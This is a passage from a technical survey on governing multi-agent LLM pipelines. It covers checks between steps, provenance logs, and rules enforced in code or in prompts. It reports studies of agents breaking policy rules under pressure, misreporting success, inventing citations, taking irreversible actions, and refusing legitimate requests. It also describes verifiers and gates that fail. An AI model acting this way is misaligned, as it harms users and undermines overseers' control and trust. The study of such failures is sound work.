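where m is the match rate, the share of outputs that the check leaves unchanged. For most of the checks that Ro and colleagues tested, it was at least 60% to 80% on instructions, programming and mathematics. With a match rate of 80%, the Boeing report would take 19.6 seconds on average and waste 0.4 agent runs. For some checks on tool use, the match rate was only 10% to 13%. At 10%, the average would be 25.2 seconds with 1.8 wasted runs, so waiting would make more sense.

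When a check changes a step's output, Sherlock sometimes keeps the later work instead of rolling back. For instructions and tool use, it measures how much the wording of the old and new versions overlaps, and keeps the later work if they are similar enough. This rule could fail badly on the Boeing report. Changing "$71.2B" to "$63.1B" in a paragraph leaves almost all the words the same, so the system might keep the 8.3% and the explanation built on the wrong figure. A financial pipeline should compare the figures themselves. For mathematics and code, Ro and colleagues found that overlap did not show whether two answers were equivalent, so Sherlock always rolls back when a check changes the output.

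Rollback can discard text, but it cannot recall an email. Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, sets a condition for running ahead that applies here, although Fareed's method starts even earlier, with a guess at the previous agent's output. The next step must meet at least one of three requirements:

- It has no outside effects, like the analyst's calculation.
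- Repeating it with the right input overwrites the first result, like saving a figure to the same cell.
- The system can hold its effect back until the check passes, like an email in a queue.

A step that immediately charges a card or sends a message meets none of these conditions, so it has to wait for the check, however likely the check is to pass.

*SPECMEM* (2026) illustrates the risk by simulating an agent that guessed its next tool calls and ran them early. Without restrictions, the agent took 124 wrong irreversible actions. It took none when developers had labelled each tool as safe or unsafe to run early and the system obeyed the labels. That result follows from the rule's design and depends on the labels being correct. A rule based on the system's confidence in its guess reduced the harm but did not eliminate it.

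Restarting agents from an earlier state also helps little if they repeat the mistake. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring an agent's state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of their 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan, a task description or a rule for when to stop, which the restarted agents would have reused. Sherlock passes a corrected output forward, which helps only if the check can supply a correct one.

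### What Sherlock gained

Ro and colleagues report that Sherlock improved accuracy by 18.3% on average compared with the same workflows without checks, but they do not say whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. If a workflow was right 40% of the time, a relative increase would bring it to about 47%, while an increase in percentage points would bring it to about 58%. Percentage points are somewhat more likely, because they use them to measure accuracy on two of the three benchmarks.

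Sherlock's gain comes from more than where it places checks. It also uses a trained model to choose the kind of check for each agent. One option has a 70-billion-parameter model criticise the 8-billion-parameter agent's work, so some of the improvement may come from involving a stronger model.

The time saving of "up to 48.7%" comes from the programming benchmark. The saving was 30.6% on mathematics and 21.9% on instruction-following. These figures compare the average time to a fully checked answer with and without running ahead, using the same checks. The 26.0% cost saving is relative to AFlow, a method that searches for a good workflow by trial and error. Neither figure means that Sherlock is faster or cheaper than a pipeline without checks.

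### Two checks for the Boeing report

If only two checks are possible, they would go after the researcher and after the analyst under Singh and Pawar's advice, and after the reviewer and after the researcher under Ro and colleagues' advice. Both place a check after the researcher, so they differ only on whether the other should follow the analyst or the reviewer.

Suppose that in 1,000 reports the researcher introduces 100 errors, the analyst 20, and the writer and reviewer 40 between them. A check after the researcher catches 75% of the errors present by then, a check after the analyst catches 60% of the analyst's own errors, and a check on the final report catches 50% of the errors still in it. The 75% is close to Singh and Pawar's result, and the other numbers are invented.

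The check after the researcher catches 75 errors. Adding one after the analyst catches 12 more, while adding one on the final report instead catches 30 of the 60 errors made after the researcher finished. Either might also find a few of the 25 errors that the first check missed. At these detection rates, the final report is the better place for a second check whenever the writer and reviewer together make more than a fifth as many errors as the analyst. If the developer could run only one check, putting it on the final report would catch 80 of the 160 errors, slightly more than the 75 caught by checking after the researcher. However, fewer agents have to redo their work when the check comes after the researcher.

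For the Boeing report, the first check should compare the researcher's figures with the filing. If code can do the lookup, the analyst can wait for the result. If a second model has to read the filing, the analyst and writer can start before the check finishes, because their work has no effect outside the pipeline.

The second check should come after the reviewer and be of a different kind. It should recompute the percentage from figures in the filing and look for a passage that supports the explanation about supply chains. It must also be able to send the report back to the agent that made the mistake, and the system should not publish the report until it passes this check.

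## How is the origin of each output recorded, and what is the record good for?

When a final check finds that the Boeing report's percentage is wrong, the governance layer has to send the work back to the agent that made the mistake. The report alone does not identify that agent, but software can use a provenance record to trace the percentage back to the figures behind it.

### The Boeing report as a graph

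A widely used format for such records is PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, build on its three core classes. An entity is a piece of data, such as a figure or a document. An activity is a process that uses some entities and generates others. An agent is whoever is responsible for an activity, and in PROV this can be a person or any kind of program, not only a language model. The Boeing pipeline has four activities:

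| Activity | Entities it used | Entities it generated | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Boeing's filing | "$71.2B" and last year's cost | Researcher |
| Calculation | "$71.2B" and last year's cost | "8.3%" | Analyst |
| Writing | "$71.2B" and "8.3%" | Paragraph on cost headwinds | Writer |
| Review | Paragraph | Approved report | Reviewer |

Joined together, the rows form a path from the filing to the report:

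filing → extraction → "$71.2B" → calculation → "8.3%" → writing → paragraph → review → report

To trace an error backwards, software starts at the report and looks up which activity generated each item and what that activity used. The links do not show which step went wrong, so a person or a program still has to compare each output with its inputs. In this example, the report matches the paragraph. The paragraph's explanation about supply chains has no support in the writer's inputs, which is a separate error. The 8.3% was calculated correctly from the two costs. The $71.2 billion does not match the filing, so that error began in the extraction step.

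Tracing forwards from "$71.2B" identifies what to withdraw: the 8.3%, the paragraph and the report. Last year's cost is not affected, so the analyst can reuse it to calculate the correct change. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a lineage that continues past a decision to the resulting action and its effects. An investment memo that had quoted the report would also need correcting, but the trace would find it only if the memo's author had recorded the link.

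### How much detail to keep

A layer can keep one record for each run, each artifact or each claim.

| One record per | What it should store | What it shows about the error |
|---|---|---|
| Run | The request, the final report, and the versions of all models, instructions and tools | Which run produced the report |
| Artifact | The agent's full prompt and response, the artifacts it received, and each gate's verdict | The analyst read a table containing "$71.2B" |
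| Claim | The source page and line, the claims it depends on, and the verdict on this claim | "8.3%" depends on "$71.2B" |

More detailed provenance records reduce how much people have to withdraw when an input is wrong. Suppose a report makes 30 claims, three of which depend on the wrong cost. If the pipeline keeps records only for whole artifacts, the entire report is flagged, rather than just those three claims. But recording each claim's origin requires splitting the text into claims and linking each one to what it depends on. Code can do this for numbers in declared fields, while prose usually needs another model, which can make mistakes. An address like DCGRA's can't replace these records because it leaves out the artifact's inputs.

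A gate's "passed" verdict means little unless the record also includes which version of the check ran and whether that check had access to the filing.

Version records help when the fault lies in the setup rather than in one output. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) describes a system in which every prompt, model, tool and policy is a separate item with fixed versions and explicit dependencies. When an item changes, the system raises the impact status of whatever depends on it. A status can only rise, and there are finitely many levels, so the process must end. The result is the same whatever the order of the updates. If a developer found that one version of the researcher's instructions confused two cost lines, they could use the version records to find every report made with it.

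Quessadda-Vial also compares five platforms for monitoring language-model applications, including LangSmith and Langfuse. All five keep versions of prompts and trace runs, but none represents the dependencies between a system's components in this way. The comparison is not independent, because Quessadda-Vial proposes a competing design, but tracing a run does differ from managing versions.

Tracing tools can exchange records through OpenTelemetry, an open standard that predates language-model agents. Its traces consist of spans, each covering one operation and usually pointing to the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry has added conventions for describing agent runs, model calls and tool calls, which its maintainers still labelled as in development in 2025. Shared conventions let different tools read the same trace, but they do not link figures to one another.

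### A working provenance system

Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance*, describe a system for scientific computing that captures these links while the work is running. It is built on Flowcept, open-source software from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, and works as follows:

1. Developers mark the functions they want to record. Alternatively, adapters watch files, databases and message queues, so that nobody has to change the program.
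2. When a marked function runs, the software notes its inputs, its outputs, the time and the machine.
3. It collects these notes in memory and sends them in batches to a central hub, which keeps recording from slowing the main work.
4. A service called the Provenance Keeper converts the notes to a common format based on PROV and stores them in a database.
5. People query the database through code, a dashboard or a language model.

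One sample record describes a chemistry calculation that took 57 milliseconds. It lists the input energies and molecular fragments under "used" and the resulting bond energies under "generated". A record for the Boeing analyst could list the two costs under "used" and 8.3 under "generated".

PROV-AGENT, from the same group, extends this system to agents. It stores each prompt and response as an entity and each model call as an activity, along with the model's name, provider and settings. In the paper's example, GPT-4o chooses a control setting for each layer printed by a metal 3D printer. Each choice influences the next, so a bad early one could affect thousands of layers. The record can show which sensor data led to a choice and which later choices depended on it. Souza and colleagues demonstrated these queries on a workflow that imitates the printer's, because the live connection to the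 sensors was unfinished. They did not measure whether the record helped anyone find errors faster.

Language models make such databases easier to search, but they can misread a correct record. In the chemistry system, the model sees a description of the database's fields and writes a query, which ordinary software runs. On 20 test questions, a GPT judge scored GPT-4's queries 0.97 out of 1 with full instructions and 0.06 with only basic ones. A Claude judge scored the queries written with full instructions 0.91. Questions about how data moved between tasks, which are needed to trace a wrong figure, led to more errors than questions about timing or hardware.

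In a live demonstration with ethanol, a scientist asked how many atoms the parent molecule had. The correct answer is nine, but the system answered 81 because its query had added up the atoms in every molecule and fragment on record. Anyone using such an answer to decide what to withdraw should therefore check the query behind it.

### Links that a model reports about itself

Software can record which pages it put into the researcher's prompt. This record is reliable but broad, because if the prompt held forty pages, it links the output to all forty. The researcher can narrow the link by citing page 31 as the source of a figure, but that citation is also generated text. The model might cite a page it never received, or a real page that does not contain the figure. Calculations are easier to trace, because if the analyst's division runs as code, the program can record exactly which two numbers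 it used.

Code can test some of the provenance links in a model's output. It can check whether page 31 was in the prompt and whether "$71.2B" appears on that page. The second test would catch the Boeing error, unless the same number appeared there for another reason. A record should therefore keep what the software logged separate from the model's output, and store any test result alongside the link it tested.

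The same caution applies to a model's stated reasons. One PROV-AGENT query retrieves the "reasoning behind the decision", which in practice means the response the model wrote. The handoff study described earlier found that an agent can cite the correct evidence and still adopt another agent's wrong conclusion, so a logged explanation is weak evidence of what determined the output.

Agents do invent sources, and automated checks for this are unreliable. *YouRA* (2026) compares three systems that write research papers. Human reviewers checked 270 of the problems that an automated auditor had flagged in those papers, including 62 citations flagged as nonexistent. They confirmed that 32 of the 62 did not exist.

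Models can also damage a provenance record by copying it incorrectly. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed claims along a chain of five agents, together with each claim's source, evidence, support status and history. The agents were small open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and each had to return all of this correctly. When one model filled all five positions, between 84% and 94% of outputs at each stage met this requirement. In a chain of five different models, 64.6% of Mistral 7B's outputs met it, compared with at least 99.67% for each of the others. Larger models would probably copy better, but a governance layer can avoid the problem by keeping the record in a database and giving agents only an identifier for each claim.

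### What a tamper-evident log proves

A record is more useful in a dispute if nobody could have changed it afterwards. The usual tool is a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. Changing even one character of the data gives a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same code for a modern hash function. A log can chain its entries together by including the previous hash in each calculation:

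hᵢ = H(entryᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two pieces of data. If someone later edits the first entry to read "$63.1B" to hide the researcher's mistake, the first hash and every hash after it will no longer match.

Despite the hash chain, a person who controls the whole log can edit an entry and recalculate the hashes, so someone outside that person's control has to keep a copy of the latest hash. The program can also digitally sign an entry with a secret key. Others can then use the matching public key to confirm that someone with the secret key signed the entry, although that could be a thief. Append-only storage, which accepts new entries but refuses to change or delete old ones, makes the log harder to edit.

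None of these methods checks whether an entry is accurate. A signed, hashed entry can prove that the researcher's program reported $71.2 billion and that nobody altered the entry afterwards, but the figure is still wrong. An invented page number also gets a valid hash. The log cannot prove that it is complete either, because an event the program never recorded has no entry to hash.

If Boeing later published an amended filing, a stored hash of the original source would show whether the person checking the figure was reading the same version as the researcher. The organisation also needs to keep a copy of the original, because the hash cannot recreate it.

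### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. Other articles require companies that supply or use such a system to retain the logs they control for at least six months. An amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in already regulated products.

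The Boeing report would probably not count as high-risk, but a system that assesses people's creditworthiness generally would. Article 12 does not require PROV, hash chains or a source for every claim. Quessadda-Vial notes that the Act and similar frameworks set out what organisations should govern and document, but not how a system should represent it. A system could therefore record the required events without enabling anyone to trace a wrong figure to its source.

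### Finding the responsible step from an ordinary log

Many systems keep only a list of messages, so researchers have tested whether language models can work out from that list where a run went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, with 184 labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

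GPT-4o named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once. Its best average for naming the right step was 14.2%, when it read the log one step at a time. Random guessing would have given about 21% for agents and 12% for steps. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy was close to zero.

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the Boeing case because it covers only runs that ended in a plausible answer. It tested 13 models on 443 runs with a wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, naming the step where the error began in 41.1% of them. Errors in using tools were much harder to locate, and the five commercial models averaged 11.6% on those. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of eleven or more.

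These scores probably understate how well models do on everyday failures, because Liu and colleagues removed every run on which four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed about the error. The task is also hard for people, whose first labels for the responsible step agreed 77.9% of the time.

Identifying the step labelled as the point of failure does not always require reading the log. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service agents and found that always choosing the last step was right for 67% to 96% of failures in three of their test sets. Most of these agents had stopped before finishing the task, and the convention is to label such failures at the point where the agent stopped. When the researchers replayed 596 failures, only 66 contained a step after which success was impossible.

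They therefore recommend subtracting the accuracy of the best position-based guess, such as "always first" or "always last". By that measure, methods have improved since 2025. The table uses the best published Who&When results they cite.

| Test | Best published step accuracy | Best position-based guess | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically built teams | 52% | 16% | 36 points |
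| Who&When, the hand-built Magentic-One system | 28% | 12% | 16 points |

Who&When Pro, a newer and larger benchmark, needs similar care. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) uses only the benchmark's 1,750 multi-agent runs because, it reports, methods already get nearly everything right on the single-agent ones. *BLADE* (2026) removed information that revealed where the benchmark's makers had inserted errors. A method could have used this information to name the right step without diagnosing the error.

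In these tests, models had to infer how information moved between steps. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) points out that attribution is difficult when logs keep the messages but not these links, and proposes making the text traceable as the agents generate it. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) instead reconstructs the links after the run. If the pipeline recorded them during the run, someone looking for the cause of "8.3%" would have two activities to check, the calculation and the extraction. This should make attribution easier, although neither Who&When nor *AgentHallu* tests it.

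Even with a perfect record, deciding responsibility would take some judgement. Both benchmarks attribute a failure to the earliest decisive error, which here is the researcher's. But the developer also didn't give the reviewer a filing to check against, and providing one might prevent more errors in future. Cases with several faults seem to be common. Naagarajan and Streif report that 81% of the 143 runs in another benchmark contained more than one labelled error.

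### Does provenance reduce errors?

Cao and Dou come closest to a direct test. They took claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted. Five agents in turn had to write a "concise verified summary" of each claim for the next agent. In one version each agent received only the previous text, and in the other it also received the claim's provenance. No agent got any new evidence. Cao and Dou then used an entailment model to check whether the fifth output still meant the same as the original claim.

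| Chain of five agents | Same meaning, text only | Same meaning, with provenance |
|---|---|---|
| One model in all positions | 62.7% | 97.0% |
| Five different models | 31.3% | 95.7% |

The agents also added much less unsupported detail. In the mixed chain, the average unsupported share of the final output fell from 59% to 3%. A similar reduction would be useful in the Boeing pipeline, where the writer added an explanation it hadn't been given.

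However, the test measures whether a claim stays the same, not whether it is true, so an agent that passed on "$71.2B" unchanged would get a perfect score. The test also counts contradictions of the original claim as changes for the worse, although some may have been corrections.

The output format, rather than the provenance, may have kept the claims stable. Agents in that version returned a structured record with a separate field for the claim, while agents in the other versions wrote free text. A sentence already in its own field is easy to copy, and the first three agents in the mixed chain preserved the meaning every time. Cao and Dou did not test the same structured format without the provenance, so the effect of the format is unknown.

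*YouRA* offers indirect evidence about the effect of provenance. It is a research agent designed to make its claims traceable to evidence, and 27 of its 30 papers used real data, compared with 17 and 11 for two rival systems. After correction for false alarms, auditors found about 317 problems in its papers, 429 in one rival's and 298 in the other's. The difference between *YouRA* and the second rival could easily be due to chance. The three systems also differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of provenance.

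Xie and colleagues' test without blocking suggests that a stored record is unlikely to reduce errors in the current run unless something acts on it, as GAAT's gate does.

A record can help people correct their earlier conclusions after a run. *Beyond Memory* (2026) describes a team that discovered a fault in its question-answering software and began to doubt its earlier experiments. The team's wiki contained the details for every question, so one member could search the old answers for hedging phrases without running the experiments again. A later rerun with the fault fixed gave 18 evidence-based answers out of 20, where the team had claimed 20. The wiki still shows the original claim next to the correction.

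## When is a rule enforced in code better than the same rule in a prompt?

A developer can write a rule into an agent's instructions, or write code that stops any action that breaks the rule. Code is better when software can tell from available data whether an action is allowed, and when nothing else enforces the rule. Many rules about meaning or manner can't be checked this way. The main tests of this question involve agents that change database records, not agents that hand work to one another.

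### Coded checks on top of a prompted policy

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) used the airline tasks of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and can look up and change bookings. The agent's instructions contain the airline's policy, but some of the tools do not enforce it. For example, the cancellation tool cancels any existing booking, even if the policy forbids it. The policy contains two warnings that the booking system does not check the cancellation rules, as *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) notes.

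An agent that breaks a rule stated only in its prompt gets no error message and may tell the customer that all went well. In 78% of failures by an agent running on GPT-4o mini, the database ended up wrong even though no tool had reported an error. Some of these failures may have been mistakes that broke no rule.

Reddy and colleagues added four gates, each a short Python function that runs before a tool changes the database. A gate reads the proposed change and the current record, then allows or rejects the change. After a rejection the tool does not run, and the agent receives the reason and can try something else. The gates reject:

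- cancellations that the policy forbids because of the fare, the timing, the insurance or flights already taken
- baggage changes that charge the wrong price or remove bags against the policy
- any change to the number of passengers
- changes to a record that the agent has not read in the current session

The policy was in the prompt in both arms, so the experiment compares prompting alone with prompting plus enforcement in code.

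| Agent | Trials per arm | Success with the prompt only | Success with gates as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, first run | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, new random seeds | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The second run makes luck an unlikely explanation for the GPT-4o mini result, although it used the same 50 tasks. The GPT-5.2 gain has not been replicated, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. The gates also made GPT-4o mini more consistent, raising the share of tasks it solved in all five attempts from 8% to 26%.

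Most of the gain came from tasks where a gate rejected something. On those 26 tasks, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, which accounts for about 10 of the 12.4 points gained overall. On the other 24 tasks, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be due to chance.

In one task, the customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with gates solved it in 16 of 16 attempts, and agents without them in at most 1 of 16. Reddy and colleagues argue that no prompt could help here, because the model knows the rule but is misled about the facts. That claim is too strong, because the gate reads only records that the agent can also read, and an instruction to check the booking before every cancellation might help. They tested neither that instruction nor a more forceful statement of the four rules, so nobody knows how much of the gain a better prompt would have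 produced. Some of the gain may also come from the rejection message, which reminds the agent of the relevant rule when the gate blocks an action.

### Good gates and bad gates

Reddy and colleagues audited five candidate gates, the four above and one for the cheapest fares. They counted a rejection as justified if the benchmark's reference solution avoids the rejected change. The last column shows how many points the success rate changed when they removed only that gate from the set of five.

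| Gate | Rejections | Justified | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 100% | −2 |
| Read before changing | 90 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage | 42 | 5% | +3 |
| Cheapest fares | 18 | 83% | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 100% | +4 |

The paper concludes that the cancellation gate produced nearly all of the gain. That gate made 161 of the 257 justified rejections and no wrong ones, which supports the conclusion. The last column supports it less well, because removing a gate responsible for most of a 12-point gain should lower the score by far more than 2 points. Removing the passenger gate raised the score even though that gate was never wrong, so these small differences may be mostly noise.

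The baggage gate stopped 40 legitimate changes and 2 forbidden ones. Code applies a badly written rule as consistently as a good one, so rerunning the gate will not reveal the problem. Someone has to compare its rejections with the correct answers.

An agent can also fail a task after a justified rejection. In one task, the agent kept triggering the same gate and failed all five attempts. GPT-5.2 did worse with gates than without them on three tasks in which gates fired.

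### When the tool already enforces the rule

Tau2-bench also has retail tasks, whose tools already enforce many of the rules. For example, if an agent tries to cancel an order that is no longer pending, the tool returns an error and changes nothing. A gate with the same rule cannot prevent any more violations, but it can add mistakes. On eight retail tasks, agents succeeded in 40 of 64 attempts without gates and 37 with them. The difference could be chance, but Reddy and colleagues also found a bug that made a gate block corrected attempts the tool would have accepted.

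The other control was the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which faulty calls mostly return errors. Success was 52.5% without the gate and 51.0% with it. The gate never fired in 200 tasks, so it cannot have caused the 1.5-point difference, which gives an idea of how much results vary between runs.

Even where tools enforce nothing, gates help only if agents try to break the rules. The airline tasks give agents many opportunities to do so: *PolicyGuard* (2026) counts 24 of the 50 as requiring a refusal. An airline whose customers seldom ask for forbidden changes would gain less than 12 points. The gain was 30 points on eight tasks that Reddy and colleagues had selected for this type of failure.

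A developer who controls the tool can put the rule inside it, so that the rule applies to every agent and program that calls the tool. A separate gate makes more sense for a tool that someone else controls.

### A gate that was itself a prompt

Im ran a larger experiment on the same benchmark and found no gate effect that stayed significant after correction for multiple tests. The experiment covered 50 airline and 40 retail tasks, two agent models (GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini) and four conditions. Im ran each combination three times, for a total of 2,160 conversations. The first condition had no gates. In the second, a verifier only recorded its objections, in the third it also sent the work back for correction, and in the fourth it could block the change.

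Im counted forbidden changes, meaning database changes in tasks that required none. Without gates, these occurred in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of retail ones. Im then compared no gates with the strictest condition for each domain and model, on forbidden changes and on whether the agent made a change exactly when the task required one. Because one of these eight tests may well look significant by chance, Im used the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence from each.

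The result most favourable to gates came from GPT-4.1 mini on airline tasks, where the forbidden change occurred only without gates in 11 pairs of conversations and only with them in 4. The strongest trend was against gates and came from GPT-4.1 on retail tasks, where 17 outcomes were right only without gates and 4 were right only with them.

Im's verifier was a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, with the policy in its own prompt, so the gate's failure is not evidence against rules enforced in code. The verifier also received only a digest of the last 20 messages, each cut to 800 characters. If the digest exceeded 6,000 characters, it was reduced to the last 8 messages. Nearly 60% of retail tool results were longer than 800 characters, compared with about 28% of airline results.

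Im traced two of the resulting errors. In one, the verifier rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it saw no confirmation that the order was pending. The status was at character 950 of a tool result, just past the point where the text was cut off. In the other, the shortened digest left out the messages in which the customer had proved their identity, and the agent eventually gave up. Im did not rerun the experiment with a repaired digest, so it is unknown how much of the harm the digest caused.

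The missing text explains why the verifier stopped valid requests, but it less obviously explains why forbidden changes still went through. Im's pair counts imply that about 54 went through with the strictest gates, compared with 60 without any gates. The verifier probably approved most of them. When Im used the same model as a judge, it passed all 11 changes that human annotators had confirmed as forbidden, even with the policy in its prompt.

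The two studies therefore probably differ mainly because they used different kinds of gate. Reddy and colleagues' code looked up the booking and applied a fixed condition, while Im's verifier judged from an extract. The agents and the outcomes also differed, and Im had only 150 airline conversations per model in each condition, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Testing both kinds of gate on the same tasks with the same agent would be more conclusive than either study alone.

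Coded checks also fail when the records they rely on are incomplete. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, give the example of an assistant asked to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file is restricted to personnel staff and managers, but the assistant can't see that. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, broke the policy in 54 to 59 of 60 such cases. A filter that examined only content judged 68.8% of all cases correctly, while a check with access to the hidden restrictions judged 93.0% correctly. Wu and Gong built that check and its database alongside the benchmark, so a company with incomplete records should expect lower accuracy.

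### Neither study tests handoffs

Both tau2-bench studies test gates on tool actions, not on handoffs between agents. A gate before a cancellation can look up the fare in the airline's database, but a gate that checks the Boeing researcher's output must first find the right line of the filing.

In El Yagoubi and colleagues' privacy test, the closest comparison for messages between agents, an instruction barely reduced leaks and an interceptor removed most of them. Xie and colleagues' layer kept out far more false claims than self-reflection did, but the layer itself used language models. No study covered here directly compares a prompted rule about factual accuracy with the same rule enforced in code at each handoff.

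### How well do current models follow written rules?

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on office tasks that the agent could finish only by breaking a rule. For example, the task might be to pay an invoice that still needed a second signature when everyone who could sign was away. The rule was either in the user's instruction or in an internal document that the task referred to. In some runs, the software also told the agent to finish the task and sent it back to work whenever it stopped early.

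| Where the rule was | Violations in an ordinary run | Violations when told to keep going |
|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Agents rarely broke a rule because they had missed it. When they were told to keep going, 98.3% of the violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. With the rule in a document and pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1.0% of tasks and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. The rule conflicts with the task in every scenario, so rates in everyday work should be lower. The study did not include the leading commercial models.

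In a sample of transcripts, the most common rule violation was using an emergency option when its conditions did not hold. Code can often prevent this easily. For example, if a tool may run only while an incident is open, the software can check for an open incident before running it.

A capable commercial model also makes mistakes with a policy in its prompt. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 had a violation rate of 14.8% and refused about 9% of legitimate requests. A separate guard model trained for the purpose reduced the violation rate to 8.2%. On types of task outside the guard's training, the rate fell from 13.2% to 7.9%. Such a guard suits rules that are too loosely defined to enforce in code but too important to leave to the agent.

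The wording of a rule matters as well. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined an agent that helped people reflect. The agent followed rules that could be checked by counting, such as a limit of two sentences per reply, much better than rules about manner. It affirmed the user in 84% of its turns when given a mild caution against being too agreeable, and in 52% when given a firmer caution and a different group of users.

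Dividing rules between code and prompts is awkward because models are least reliable at following the rules that only a prompt can express. Prompts work best for rules that code could also check.

### Delivering rules to the prompt by software

Software can at least ensure that the right rules are in front of the model. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Act*, describe middleware that works as follows:

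1. Before each model call, it looks up the rules for this agent, this workflow and the current situation, plus those that apply everywhere.
2. It adds them to the agent's instructions, each with a reason.
3. The agent states what it intends to do, compares this with the rules, and decides to proceed, change its plan or ask a person.
4. The software stores the agent's stated reasoning in a log.

A manager can change a rule without redeploying any agent, and a temporary rule can take effect automatically, for instance during a supply disruption. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that moving rules from documents into instructions is worthwhile, although they put the rules in the user's message and Bandara and colleagues use the system prompt.

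Bandara and colleagues tried this on a four-agent supply chain for supermarkets, with ten runs of each of four scenarios. The agents decided correctly in 38 of 40 runs, and the procedure added 0.65 seconds per action. All 19 requests for human review were justified, but one other run needed review and had no request. That run involved a $45,000 order, which should have gone to a manager under a rule for orders above $10,000 that a single line of code can check.

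The study does not support the claim that rules in an agent's reasoning work better than outside enforcement, because it did not test the same rules in code or without the middleware. In one scenario, an agent declined to contact an unverified supplier. Bandara and colleagues say this shows agents applying rules to unforeseen cases, but one of the agent's rules explicitly forbade such contact. They recommend adding deterministic enforcement wherever an application needs certainty.

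### Taking the tool away

*Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes a simpler approach in a system for drug discovery. The system filters each worker agent's list of tools by the agent's role. For example, a worker that searches the literature does not receive the tools for docking simulations, which predict how a molecule binds to a protein and use a lot of computing time. A looser mode, meant for debugging, gives every worker all the tools.

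Removing a tool avoids some of the weaknesses of both gates and prompts, because there is no condition to get wrong on each call and no instruction for the agent to weigh against its task. However, it also blocks the tool's permitted uses. An airline agent needs the cancellation tool for permitted cancellations, so only a gate or a prompt can separate those from the forbidden ones.

With the largest Qwen model tested, Mozi answered 33 of 54 classification tasks correctly, against 20 for Biomni, another agent system, but the two systems differ in too many other ways to tell how much the filtering helps. Cao and colleagues found that agents had great difficulty choosing from a very long list of tools, so a shorter list might help agents as well as restrict them.

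### Code and prompts compared

| | Rule in code | Rule in a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Same verdict every time for the same data | Depends on the model, the wording, the rule's position and the pressure to finish |
| Flexibility | Covers only conditions the developer wrote | Can cover meaning and unforeseen cases |
| Cost | Work to write and test, then almost nothing per check | Quick to write, but uses tokens at every call |
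| Auditability | Anyone can rerun the check on the stored data | The log shows that the rule was present and what reason the model gave |
| False blocks | Repeats any error in the rule | Vary from run to run |

Writing the code can take substantial work. *LEANGUARD* (2026) translates the enforceable parts of three customer-service policies into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The translation covers 43 tools with 45 rules in 583 lines. An automated procedure drafted the rules and people corrected them. Two of the final rules are stricter than the written policy, so they can block actions the policy permits.

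The supply chain test shows the limits of auditing a log of reasons. Its records were complete in all 40 runs, including the two in which the agent found the right rules but reached the wrong decision. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) instead records what the model proposed separately from what the host program authorised, so an auditor can see whether a forbidden action happened because the model proposed it or because the program failed to stop it. The paper describes the design and does not claim that it guarantees safety.

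### Which rules go where

A rule suits code when the governance layer can read the facts the rule depends on and a single violation could do serious harm. Examples include spending limits, required approvals and bans on changing certain fields. If an agent never needs a tool, removing the tool is better than writing a rule against its use. Checking the "$71.2B" figure also suits code, provided that software can find the matching line in the filing.

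Prompts suit rules that depend on meaning, tone or priorities, such as "Explain the change in costs in plain language", and rules whose violations are easy to correct. A low-stakes rule that code could check by counting, such as a limit on the length of a summary, can also stay in the prompt, because models follow such rules fairly well and a long summary does little damage.

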